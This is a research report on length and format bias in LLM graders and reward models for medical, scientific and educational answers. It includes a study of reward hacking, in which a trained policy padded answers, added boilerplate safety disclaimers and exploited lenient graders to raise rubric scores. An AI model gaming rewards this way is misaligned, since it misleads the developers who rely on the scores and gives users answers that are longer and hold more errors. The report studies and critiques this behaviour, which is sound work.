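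Judges matched human verdicts more often on ResearchQA than on SciArena-Eval. Yifei and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with ResearchQA's annotators 71% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time. Adding scores for how well each answer covered a list of expected points raised the model's agreement to 74%. On SciArena-Eval, the same model matched human verdicts 60.5% of the time.

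Several differences could explain the gap of more than ten points. ResearchQA combines the votes of several annotators where possible, which removes some of the noise. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote one of the two answers in every pair it judged. Length may contribute too. If GPT-4.1-mini favours longer answers, as three of the four judges tested by Hou and colleagues do, it would agree more often with annotators who also chose the longer answer.

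SciArena-Eval gives only one accuracy figure for each judge, so it can't show how many errors come from a preference for length and how many from a lack of specialist knowledge. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the researcher chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one would help distinguish the two. A judge that relies on length would do much better on the first group, while one that only lacks specialist knowledge would do about equally badly on both.

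## How rubric graders pay for length in medicine and research

Padding should work less well on a rubric grader than on other automated graders, because repeating a fact earns no extra points. But a longer answer can include more facts, and most rubrics mainly list things an answer should contain. Most of the evidence on how rubrics affect length comes from medicine, where doctors or language models write a separate list of criteria for each question.

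### Criteria for what is present and what is absent

Suppose a rubric for a question about iron tablets has ten criteria worth 10 points each. Nine each require a particular fact or piece of advice, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short answer that meets four of the nine and has no errors scores 50 points. A longer answer that meets seven but makes one false statement scores 70. A second false statement would not lower the score, because the answer has already lost the 10 points for accuracy.

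Under these rules, adding a sentence usually raises the expected score. If the sentence has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion and a 10% chance of introducing the first error, it gains 2 points on average and loses 1. Once the answer contains an error, further errors don't lower the score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rubrics that work much like this one. They used the rubric score as the reward for training a policy:

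$$R = \frac{w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_d g_d}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_d}$$

Each *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *g* is 1 if the grader judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The general version of the formula also allows negative criteria, which describe faults, but the training data contained none. Criteria about errors took the form "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements", so an answer could fail to earn these points, but its score couldn't fall below zero.

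A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what the grader has to check. The table also shows the share of available credit that the policy's answers earned before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Credit before training | Credit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
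| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first five rows are presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and they carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two rows are absence criteria and carry 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

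The 90.2% figure slightly overstates the reward for length because it includes style criteria, such as clear, jargon-free language, that extra sentences don't help to meet. And about half of the weight is for specific facts, so much of the extra credit for longer answers is for useful content.

Other points are much easier to earn. The total score rose 13.5 points, from 29.2% to 42.7%, and safety disclaimers account for about 2.9 of those points, or more than a fifth (8.4% of the weight multiplied by a rise of 34.9 points). A policy can get much of the disclaimer gain by adding a standard sentence about consulting a doctor.

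The accuracy criteria did little to discourage errors. Before training, the policy earned only 36.2% of the points for containing no errors. Once an answer had lost those points, further errors did not lower its score.

### What training on these rubrics did to the answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, separately on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the rubric grader. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

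Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, on the medical test questions and on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

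| Rating without a rubric | Medical questions, before / after | HealthBench, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 / 5.63 | 4.60 / 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 / 4.00 | 4.78 / 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 / 2.80 | 5.42 / 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 / 4.82 | 5.82 / 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 / 5.61 | 5.11 / 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 / 3.89 | 4.64 / 4.41 |

Factual correctness may have fallen without the policy becoming more error-prone, because the rating depends on the number of errors in an answer. An answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If an answer grows from 10 claims with one error to 28 claims with three, its rating falls from 5 to 3, although its error rate barely changes (from 10% to 11%).

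Among answers to the same prompt, those that earned more presence points tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Presence points had almost no correlation with the error rate (−0.01), so the additional claims were probably about as reliable as the others, but there were more wrong ones for a patient to act on.

The judges' instructions also favoured the original model, because they included conciseness among the rated qualities and ranked a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medicine, but it makes the judges' overall preference for shorter answers less surprising. However, general LLM judges preferred longer answers in most of the tests described earlier, and a simple instruction to ignore length barely changed their verdicts on research questions. No doctors compared the answers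 from before and after training, so people might not share the judges' preference.

Mahmoud and colleagues claim only a correlation between presence criteria and length. Across eight stages of training, answers that earned more presence points tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt (correlation 0.53), while absence points had no relationship with length. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences between prompts but not the effect of training, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. A better test would be to train a second policy with more weight on absence criteria and see whether its answers stay shorter. The researchers list this kind of experiment as a next step.

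Answers to HealthBench prompts grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, less than answers to the medical test questions did. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which, by weight, concern the absence of something from an answer. But they didn't train the policy on HealthBench, so its criteria can't have affected answer length. The prompts are a more likely reason for the smaller growth.

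HealthBench is still a useful check because physicians wrote its criteria and some of them deduct points. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 out of 100, while its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly. Even a rubric with deductions can therefore give higher scores to answers that judges rate lower without it.

### When the grader also makes mistakes

Graders add to the problem when they credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger judges review the criteria that each training grader had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, all three judges rejected 39% of this new credit at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and showed no upward trend.

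The grader made three kinds of mistakes, each roughly a third of the total. It gave credit when an answer met only some of a criterion's requirements, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. An answer that touches briefly on many topics gives such a grader more chances to make each mistake.

| Subject and training grader | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
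|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

In both subjects, the weaker grader led to longer answers and a larger loss of quality. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers grew less in the science run with GPT-4o-mini than in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, yet their overall rating fell further. Some of the loss probably came from vague or incomplete statements that the weaker grader accepted. The science run with the stronger grader lost the least quality, although judges without a rubric still preferred the original model in most comparisons. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

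### HealthBench Professional's charge for length

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional contains 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. They include requests for advice on a patient, help with documents and questions about medical research. The benchmark adjusts its scores for length, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe the adjustment as 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000:

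$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 0.0000294 \times (\text{characters} - 2000)$$

Scores run from 0 to 1. An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the threshold and loses 0.071 (0.0000294 × 2,400), or about 7 points out of 100.

The adjustment weakens the incentive to write more without removing it. A 200-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.6 points. If a criterion is worth 5 points, adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 12% chance of meeting that criterion. This discourages speculative additions, but adding a sentence that probably contains a required fact is still clearly worthwhile. The penalty per character is the same for a discharge letter as for a question about a single dose.

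Cruz and Rey-Blanco do not make fully clear how the adjustment treats answers under 2,000 characters. They describe a penalty on characters above that threshold, but also say that the adjustment is meant to reward shorter responses. An answer of 1,000 characters would gain 2.9 points if the formula applied in both directions, and nothing if it applied only above the threshold. This matters for training because a bonus would reward a policy for continuing to cut after it had removed the padding.

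Cruz and Rey-Blanco developed MDIA, a system of several linked language models, at the company TietAI. Their main objection to short clinical answers is that they leave out content the rubric asks for, such as doses, thresholds and warning signs. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47 out of 100. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71.

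These averages come from different questions, so they don't show what would happen if the same answer were shorter. A brief refusal of a dangerous request, for instance, may score badly for reasons unrelated to its length. The two length ranges with the highest averages aren't next to each other, which suggests that the mix of questions also affects the averages.

Two versions of MDIA allow a more direct comparison. Cruz and Rey-Blanco instructed the later version to keep answers within 3,000 characters and to cut "verbosity, never content". The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 67.7 to 65.9 according to the paper's results table, but rose according to a footnote.

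It is unclear whether these scores include the length adjustment. The paper attributes the gain under GPT-5.4 to a smaller length penalty, which implies that they do, but its scoring formula has no term for length. The two possibilities lead to different conclusions:

| GPT-5.4 scores | 4,383 characters | 2,789 characters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 61.7 | 62.7 | +1.1 |
| Without adjustment, if the reported scores include it | 68.7 | 65.0 | −3.6 |
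| With adjustment, if the reported scores omit it | 54.7 | 60.4 | +5.7 |

The values in the last two rows are approximate because they come from applying the formula to average lengths. If the reported scores include the adjustment, the shorter answers lost 3.6 points of rubric credit despite the instruction to keep all the content, which would support the objection. If they omit it, the shorter answers lost no credit and may have gained a little. Gemini's lower score fits the first possibility better, but each score has a sampling error of about two points.

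The adjustment is also large enough to affect comparisons between systems. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that MDIA leads OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians by 62.7 to 59.0. The formula would deduct the same 3.7 points for about 1,270 characters. Cruz and Rey-Blanco give no average length for ChatGPT for Clinicians, so readers can't compare the two systems under the other scoring method.

### The same models at three lengths

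Researchers can estimate how much length raises rubric scores by asking one model to answer the same questions at different levels of detail. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 open-ended cases from Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of clinical questions.

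DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters under the concise prompt to 1,905 under the detailed one, and Qwen's grew from 824 to 2,519. Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 5.75 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters. Although this is almost twice the HealthBench Professional rate, the two aren't comparable because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter.

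Unlike the comparison of MDIA answers by length, the experiment holds both the questions and the model constant. But the detailed prompt changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the slope combines both effects, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It measures how much higher the grader scores a fuller answer, without isolating how much of the increase comes from padding.

Grader errors probably don't explain much of why longer answers score higher. The automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians 94.5% of the time on a sample of 1,296 judgements about DeepSeek's answers to laboratory cases. The rubric itself favors longer answers. For example, some criteria require an answer to state a medical rule and name its source, although the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case, so a short answer can reach the right conclusion and still lose points.

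Med Evidence Bench also penalises errors much more heavily than the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used. An answer that contains any of the listed safety-critical errors scores zero for that question. Scores still rose with length, probably because these errors were too rare for the penalty to discourage padding. The ten models in the full evaluation averaged 97.6% on the safety criteria.

Zhao and colleagues used the slope to adjust the scores of all ten models. They included two kinds of open-ended cases. Standardised cases contain a clear question and the necessary information. Laboratory cases contain a patient's full report with little context, and the model has to find the problem. The table shows some of the leading scores out of 100.

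| Cases | Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Baichuan-M4 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Standardised | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| Standardised | Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| Standardised | Kimi-K3 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Laboratory | OpenEvidence | 44.7 | 42.4 |
| Laboratory | Baichuan-M4 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| Laboratory | Kimi-K3 | 34.5 | 35.8 |

This adjustment can raise or lower a score because it compares the length of each model's answers with a reference length for that kind of case. Doubao's loss of 4.6 points implies that its answers were about 800 characters longer than the reference. Kimi-K3 gained 1.4 points on the standardised cases and moved from fourth place to second. The order of the models on the laboratory cases didn't change.

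The adjusted scores are only a rough guide, since Zhao and colleagues measured the slope in two models and applied it to ten. The adjustment penalizes length at the same rate whether a model fills its long answers with relevant evidence or repeats itself.

### When longer answers earn no more

Some rubrics don't give longer answers higher scores. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in subjects such as physics, chemistry, biology and geography. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote three sets of answers, one each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the same six configurations graded all of them.

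Within a typical question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader. Yet Sonnet and Luna had almost identical average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks, even though Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long (roughly 520 characters against 230).

A small invented example shows how both findings can be true. Six answers to one question might look like this:

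| Writer | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, first answer | 210 | 0.80 |
| Brief, second answer | 230 | 0.87 |
| Brief, third answer | 250 | 0.93 |
| Wordy, first answer | 490 | 0.81 |
| Wordy, second answer | 520 | 0.88 |
| Wordy, third answer | 550 | 0.94 |

The graders can't be rewarding character count itself, even though length and score have a rank correlation of 0.71 across the six answers. The wordy writer uses 290 more characters on average than the brief writer but scores only 0.01 higher. Within the brief writer's answers, an increase of just 40 characters goes with a gain of 0.13. Each writer's longer answers probably score higher because they cover more of the required points.

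Lin explains the real results this way and calls the pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The differences in quality support this explanation. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long.

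Writing more could also add fewer marks under the examination rubrics, because Luna could already earn 93% of them in about 234 characters. Under the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the policy initially earned only 29% of the credit, so almost any relevant addition had a chance of earning more. Length may therefore raise scores mainly when a rubric lists far more points than a normal answer contains.

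Most of the examination questions also had an official answer for the grader to consult. In a test on 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answers where they existed, and the grades remained about as reliable. Removing the official answers as well raised the average score by 0.074 and made the graders agree less. Lin's comparison of long and short answers used the full rubrics, so it doesn't show whether a preference for length would appear without an official answer.

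The equal averages are also weaker evidence than they look, because the long and short answers came from different models. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the graders slightly favoured length, the two effects could cancel out. No human examiner marked the answers, so their true quality is unknown. Comparing each model's own concise and detailed answers to the same examination questions, as Zhao and colleagues did with clinical cases, would avoid this problem.

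## Automated marking of student work and rewards for teaching answers

Some automated graders in education mark essays and answers that students have written. Others score what a language model says to a student, usually so that developers can choose or train a better tutor. A length or style bias in these graders gives some students the wrong mark and can also change how the tutor teaches.

### Essay length and marks

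Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared language models' marks with human marks on almost 40,000 student essays from three public datasets. They used open models without extra training for the task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agreed most closely with the human markers, and the table shows how strongly the model's marks and the human marks correlate with word count.

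| Dataset | Writers | What the markers score | Human marks and length | Llama's marks and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | US students in grades 6 to 10 | Overall quality | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Learners of English | Content, organisation, language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English | Cohesion and five language skills | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues infer from the first row that Llama is less sensitive to length than human markers and follows the rubric more strictly. But random error in Llama's marks would also weaken their correlation with length. The agreement scores, averages and spreads in the paper imply a correlation of about 0.61 between Llama's ASAP marks and the human ones. If Llama's marks were the human marks plus random error, their correlation with length would be about 0.43 (0.61 × 0.71), slightly below the actual 0.47.

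The same calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.2 on DREsS and 0.1 on ELLIPSE, well below the actual 0.39 and 0.33. These predictions are rough because the paper doesn't explain how it combined the separate scores, and errors in the human marks would raise all three predictions somewhat. The gaps still suggest that Llama gives more weight than human markers do to length, or to something correlated with it, when it marks language learners' work. ASAP 2.0 shows little sign of a difference in either direction.

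The correlation of 0.71 between length and human marks is high enough that length alone could account for about half of the variation in the ASAP marks (0.71² = 0.50). Some of the correlation probably reflects age, since tenth-graders tend to write more and better than sixth-graders.

Length is a fairer cue in a timed essay than in a chatbot's answer. A language model can produce another paragraph with almost no effort, but a student has to think of one and write it before time runs out. A very short essay is often unfinished or has an undeveloped argument. A cue that works on average can still be unfair to individuals, such as slow typists or students who make the same argument in fewer words. Length also becomes less reliable once students know it is a cue, especially in a task like ASAP 2.0, where they write about source texts and could copy from them to fill space. Markers should therefore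 give credit for the development that usually makes an essay longer, not for the word count itself. We can't tell from the ASAP correlations whether human markers do this.

### Severity and compressed marks

Kucia and colleagues conclude that the models' main fault is marking too harshly. On ELLIPSE, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's marks were lower than the human markers' by 1.04 points for grammar, 1.05 for spelling and punctuation conventions, and only 0.12 for cohesion. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may apply a native speaker's standard because the prompts did not give the students' age or first language.

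The evidence for severity is strong on ELLIPSE, but length could still matter. Severity is an average difference, so a school could correct it by adding about one point to every grammar mark, but long essays would keep whatever advantage they had over short ones. Severity is also not the main problem in every setting. When Llama had the full ASAP rubric in its prompt, its marks averaged only 0.05 points below the human marks but matched them exactly on only 47% of the essays.

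Other studies have found automated markers to be too generous. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a GPT grader set up to be harsh gave Estonian school-leaving essays an average of 18.2 points out of 27, while human markers gave an average of 13.95. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a similar result for ChatGPT on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays.

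A narrower range of marks could explain some of this disagreement. Llama's marks varied less than the human marks on nearly every scale that Kucia and colleagues tested. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) cites a study of psychology essays in which a language model was more lenient than instructors on weak work and harsher on strong work. If a marker halves each essay's distance from 60, an essay worth 80 gets 70 and one worth 40 gets 50. This marker will look harsh in a class that deserves an average of 70 and lenient in a class that deserves 50.

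A marker that compresses its marks toward the middle can look biased against length. If the better essays in a class are usually longer, it will take marks from long essays and add them to short ones, even if it ignores length. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from the GPT and Llama families gave short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than human raters did, which compression may partly explain.

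### Padding in student answers

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested what happens when a student pads an answer, which correlations can't show. It used 545 short answers from a test of personal and professional skills, in which students read about situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project and explained how they would respond. In the scoring system, language models look for relevant features in an answer, such as a way of resolving the conflict, and a regression converts these features into a score from 1 to 5.

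| Text added to each answer | Mean words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Copying the answer lowered the score slightly. In an earlier scoring system cited by Walsh and Ivan, which was built on a smaller kind of language model, the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the situation made answers 77% longer but had no effect on scores. Only the stock sentence raised them, perhaps because it resembles something the system rewards. Adding it also made the scores less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

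The test covers crude padding in very short answers, and its results may not apply to essays. Walsh and Ivan also work for the testing company Acuity Insights and developed the system themselves. Still, the results show that a language model can mark student work without giving higher marks for extra words, at least when its designers have it look for specific content.

### Slang, grammar and non-native phrasing

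Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects marks when the content stays the same. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language (such as "boom" before the value of *x* in a mathematics answer) and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. This gave 180 altered answers.

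Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every answer on a scale of 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or style. The table shows how many points the altered essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

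All six penalties are statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points from mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. With so many comparisons, one result of that size could easily be due to chance. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that style matters less when a marker can verify the answer, as with the solution to an equation.

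The paper is a small preprint, with 20 questions per subject and two models. No real students wrote the answers, and the paper describes no independent check that the altered essays were as good as the originals. Turning a formal argument into slang can make it less precise, so part of the largest penalty may be deserved. Grammar errors are less likely to change the argument, which makes the smaller penalties of 0.30 and 0.60 better evidence of bias. The original answers were all fairly good, with human scores between 7 and 10, so the experiment doesn't show whether polished writing can earn a wrong mathematics answer a high score, which is the more serious danger in science.

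Walsh and Ivan found that spelling errors affected scores much less. When they altered 30% of the characters by randomly changing, deleting or inserting letters, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. Their system checks for specific features in an answer, whereas Jadhav and colleagues asked for one overall mark. The different results may be due to this difference in design or to the newer models that Walsh and Ivan used.

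Human markers also reward polish, sometimes because the rubric gives points for it. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three Korean language and literature students score essays on a 100-point rubric. Essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher than student essays, and 8.19 of those points came from spelling norms and appropriate register. The comparison included only six student essays, but it shows how a rubric can give well-presented essays a large advantage. A teacher may want that in a writing test, but in a biology test those points would measure the wrong skill.

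### Why a short hint can be the better answer

Unlike a student's essay or an ordinary chatbot answer, a tutor's reply should help the student do the next step, so a complete and correct solution can be a poor reply. In an example from Petukhova and Kochmar's *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and the student answers 99. One possible reply, 27 words long, reminds the student to multiply before adding and sets out the calculation. The other is "Great try! What was your first step?"

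Human annotators preferred the short question, although it scored 3.30 on the paper's initial weighted checklist and the longer reply scored 4.55. The longer reply received full credit for identifying and locating the mistake, but it may explain a mistake the student didn't make, because adding before multiplying would give 66, not 99. The short question would help the tutor find out what the student did.

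A short reply can still be unhelpful. "Try again" gives the student nothing to work with, and a bare "56" gives the answer away. The annotators also agreed that a tutor should provide the solution once hints have failed. A verbosity bias could therefore teach a tutor to explain everything at the first mistake, and a brevity bias could teach it to withhold a worked solution from a student who is stuck. Reward models that mark down long but correct GSM8K solutions may be prone to the second error.

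People's impressions of conciseness don't reliably match length in tutoring either. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared excerpts from human and AI tutoring conversations without knowing which was which. They rated the human tutors as less concise, although the human conversations were shorter. The instructions asked them to consider how much progress the tutor made in the excerpt, so their conciseness ratings may reflect how quickly the tutor made progress more than word count.

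### Reward models trained for tutoring

General reward models don't seem to learn these distinctions from ordinary preference data. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 482 pairs of replies to students' mistakes. In each pair, a novice teacher wrote one reply and an expert teacher revised it to make the other. Two reward models that did well on general chat, including an earlier Skywork model, preferred the expert's version only slightly more often than chance. LLM judges chose it less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching guidelines in the prompt.

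Macina and colleagues trained a small reward model on about 8,100 pairs of tutoring replies. They labelled a reply as better if it met more teaching criteria, such as asking a guiding question, and as worse if it revealed part of the solution. The model preferred the expert's reply in 84% of the test pairs. Its training labels came from annotations of teaching quality and from the strategies teachers used, rather than from teachers' direct choices between replies.

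The 84% may overstate how well the reward model judges teaching. Petukhova and Kochmar point out that the novice replies are often generic, such as "check your answer", which makes them easy to recognise. They tested the same model on 414 pairs based on human choices, and it was 69% accurate. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that penalised padded arithmetic, reached 64%. Their own best model reached 74% with only half a billion parameters. That lead is uncertain, because they tried many mixtures of training data and chose the best ones by their scores on this test. Their four annotators were graduates in computer science or language processing, and the paper doesn't describe them as teachers.

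Neither paper's main results include a test for length or format bias, and both training sets could introduce these biases. Macina and colleagues favour guiding questions over replies that contain solution steps, so their model could learn to reward question marks or penalise numbers. Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 improve weak replies, for instance by pointing out the mistake, and labelled the improved versions as better. Such improvements will often add words, and if they usually do, the reward model could learn to favour longer replies.

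In MathTutorBench, the reward model preferred replies from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, to teachers' replies in 64% of short conversations, even though Llama correctly located students' mistakes only 41% of the time. Llama may phrase hints well without identifying the error, or the reward model may favor something about its style. Researchers could test this by scoring a short hint, a padded version of it, and full solutions of the same two lengths. A good tutoring reward model should score both hints above both solutions when the student has just made a first mistake, and below them after several hints have failed.

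Some developers reward a whole conversation instead of a single reply. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a judge that gives one point for each of five qualities, such as adapting to the learner and managing cognitive load. All five are things a conversation should contain, like the presence criteria in medical rubrics. *PEARL* (2026) uses a wider set of criteria, including whether the tutor gives the answer away, and deducts points for the number of turns. The deduction discourages endless questioning but could encourage a tutor to put more into each reply. The criteria for answer leakage and cognitive load would have to prevent that.

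*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) bases part of the tutor's reward on how well the student solves the problem after the conversation. A language model plays the student and attempts the problem several times. If six of eight attempts are correct, the tutor scores 0.75. The length of the tutor's replies doesn't directly affect this score, but a tutor could still get full marks by revealing the answer. The method therefore subtracts a penalty if any of several LLM judges rejects the teaching. Those judges could reintroduce style bias, and a simulated student may not learn from a hint as a child would.

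### Edu-QuRating and the reward for answer structure

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, compared a reward for educational quality with a reward for the form of an answer. The answers in this experiment were for teachers, in response to requests for help with teaching reading and writing in the first years of school.

Garrod and colleagues built the educational reward by having GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of web texts on criteria such as accuracy, engagement and clear sequencing. For most criteria, they instructed it not to base its choice on length. They then trained a smaller model with a Bradley-Terry loss to predict these choices, and it matched GPT-4.1-mini's preference in about 92% of new pairs. The smaller model therefore reproduces GPT-4.1-mini's judgments closely, probably including any biases that the instructions failed to remove.

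The answer-structure reward uses a reference answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small LLM judge gives a new answer one point if it matches the reference's length, one if it matches the formatting, and one if it follows the instructions equally well. Garrod and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each reward separately and then with both. Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's on 73 new tasks.

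| Reward | Wins on pedagogical quality | Wins on following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer structure | 68.24% | 64.86% |
| Educational quality | 77.70% | 40.54% |
| Both | 81.08% | 68.24% |

The first row shows that a reward with no direct measure of teaching quality can produce answers that an LLM judge rates as better teaching. Format bias is one possible explanation. The judge's prompt for pedagogical quality included an instruction to ignore format and length, but similar instructions had little effect on the judges that Hou and colleagues tested. But the answers may also be more useful, because one of the three points is for following instructions, and a well-organised lesson plan can be easier for a teacher to use. Rewarding a match with the reference's length also discourages answers that are too long as well as those that are too short, so it doesn't simply favour longer answers.

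The educational reward did better on pedagogical quality, but the judge's criteria overlapped with those used to build the reward. With only 73 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of around five points, so the 3.4-point gain from combining the rewards could easily be chance. The drop to 40.54% on following instructions is also uncertain, but it is plausible because the educational reward model scores a text without checking it against the request. A policy can therefore raise its score without meeting a request for three objectives of under 12 words each. Garrod and colleagues don't report how long the trained answers were, and no teachers compared them.

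## Methods for removing length and format from a reward

A reward model that returns only a number can't be told to ignore length, so developers have to change its training data, its network or its scores. Some corrections require full retraining, while others take seconds on an ordinary processor. All of them risk removing credit that a longer answer deserves.

### Balancing the training data

Both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that a reward model can therefore get many pairs right without using the prompt, by picking the answer with the more popular style. In their dataset of 700,000 pairs, the longer answer was chosen about 60% of the time.

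RRM (robust reward model) keeps these pairs and adds new ones that use answers from other prompts. The labels follow three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

Suppose a long, bulleted answer about salt and ice won its original comparison. An added pair might place it under a question about photosynthesis, alongside a short answer on photosynthesis that is labeled as better. The rules for adding pairs treat originally chosen and originally rejected answers alike, so a style that was more common among the chosen answers no longer predicts the label in the added pairs, even if nobody listed that style in advance.

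Each original pair yields 14 new ones, most of them very easy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 20 percentage points. This left 2.4 million pairs in total. The filter probably does much to balance length between chosen and rejected answers, because a reward model that favours long answers will make most of its errors on pairs where the off-topic answer is long and the relevant one is short. In the final dataset, chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

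Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came mostly from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that style matters less in mathematics and code, but that would only explain why accuracy didn't improve on reasoning questions, not why it fell by four points. The drop matters for this report because reasoning is probably the part of RewardBench closest to scientific answers.

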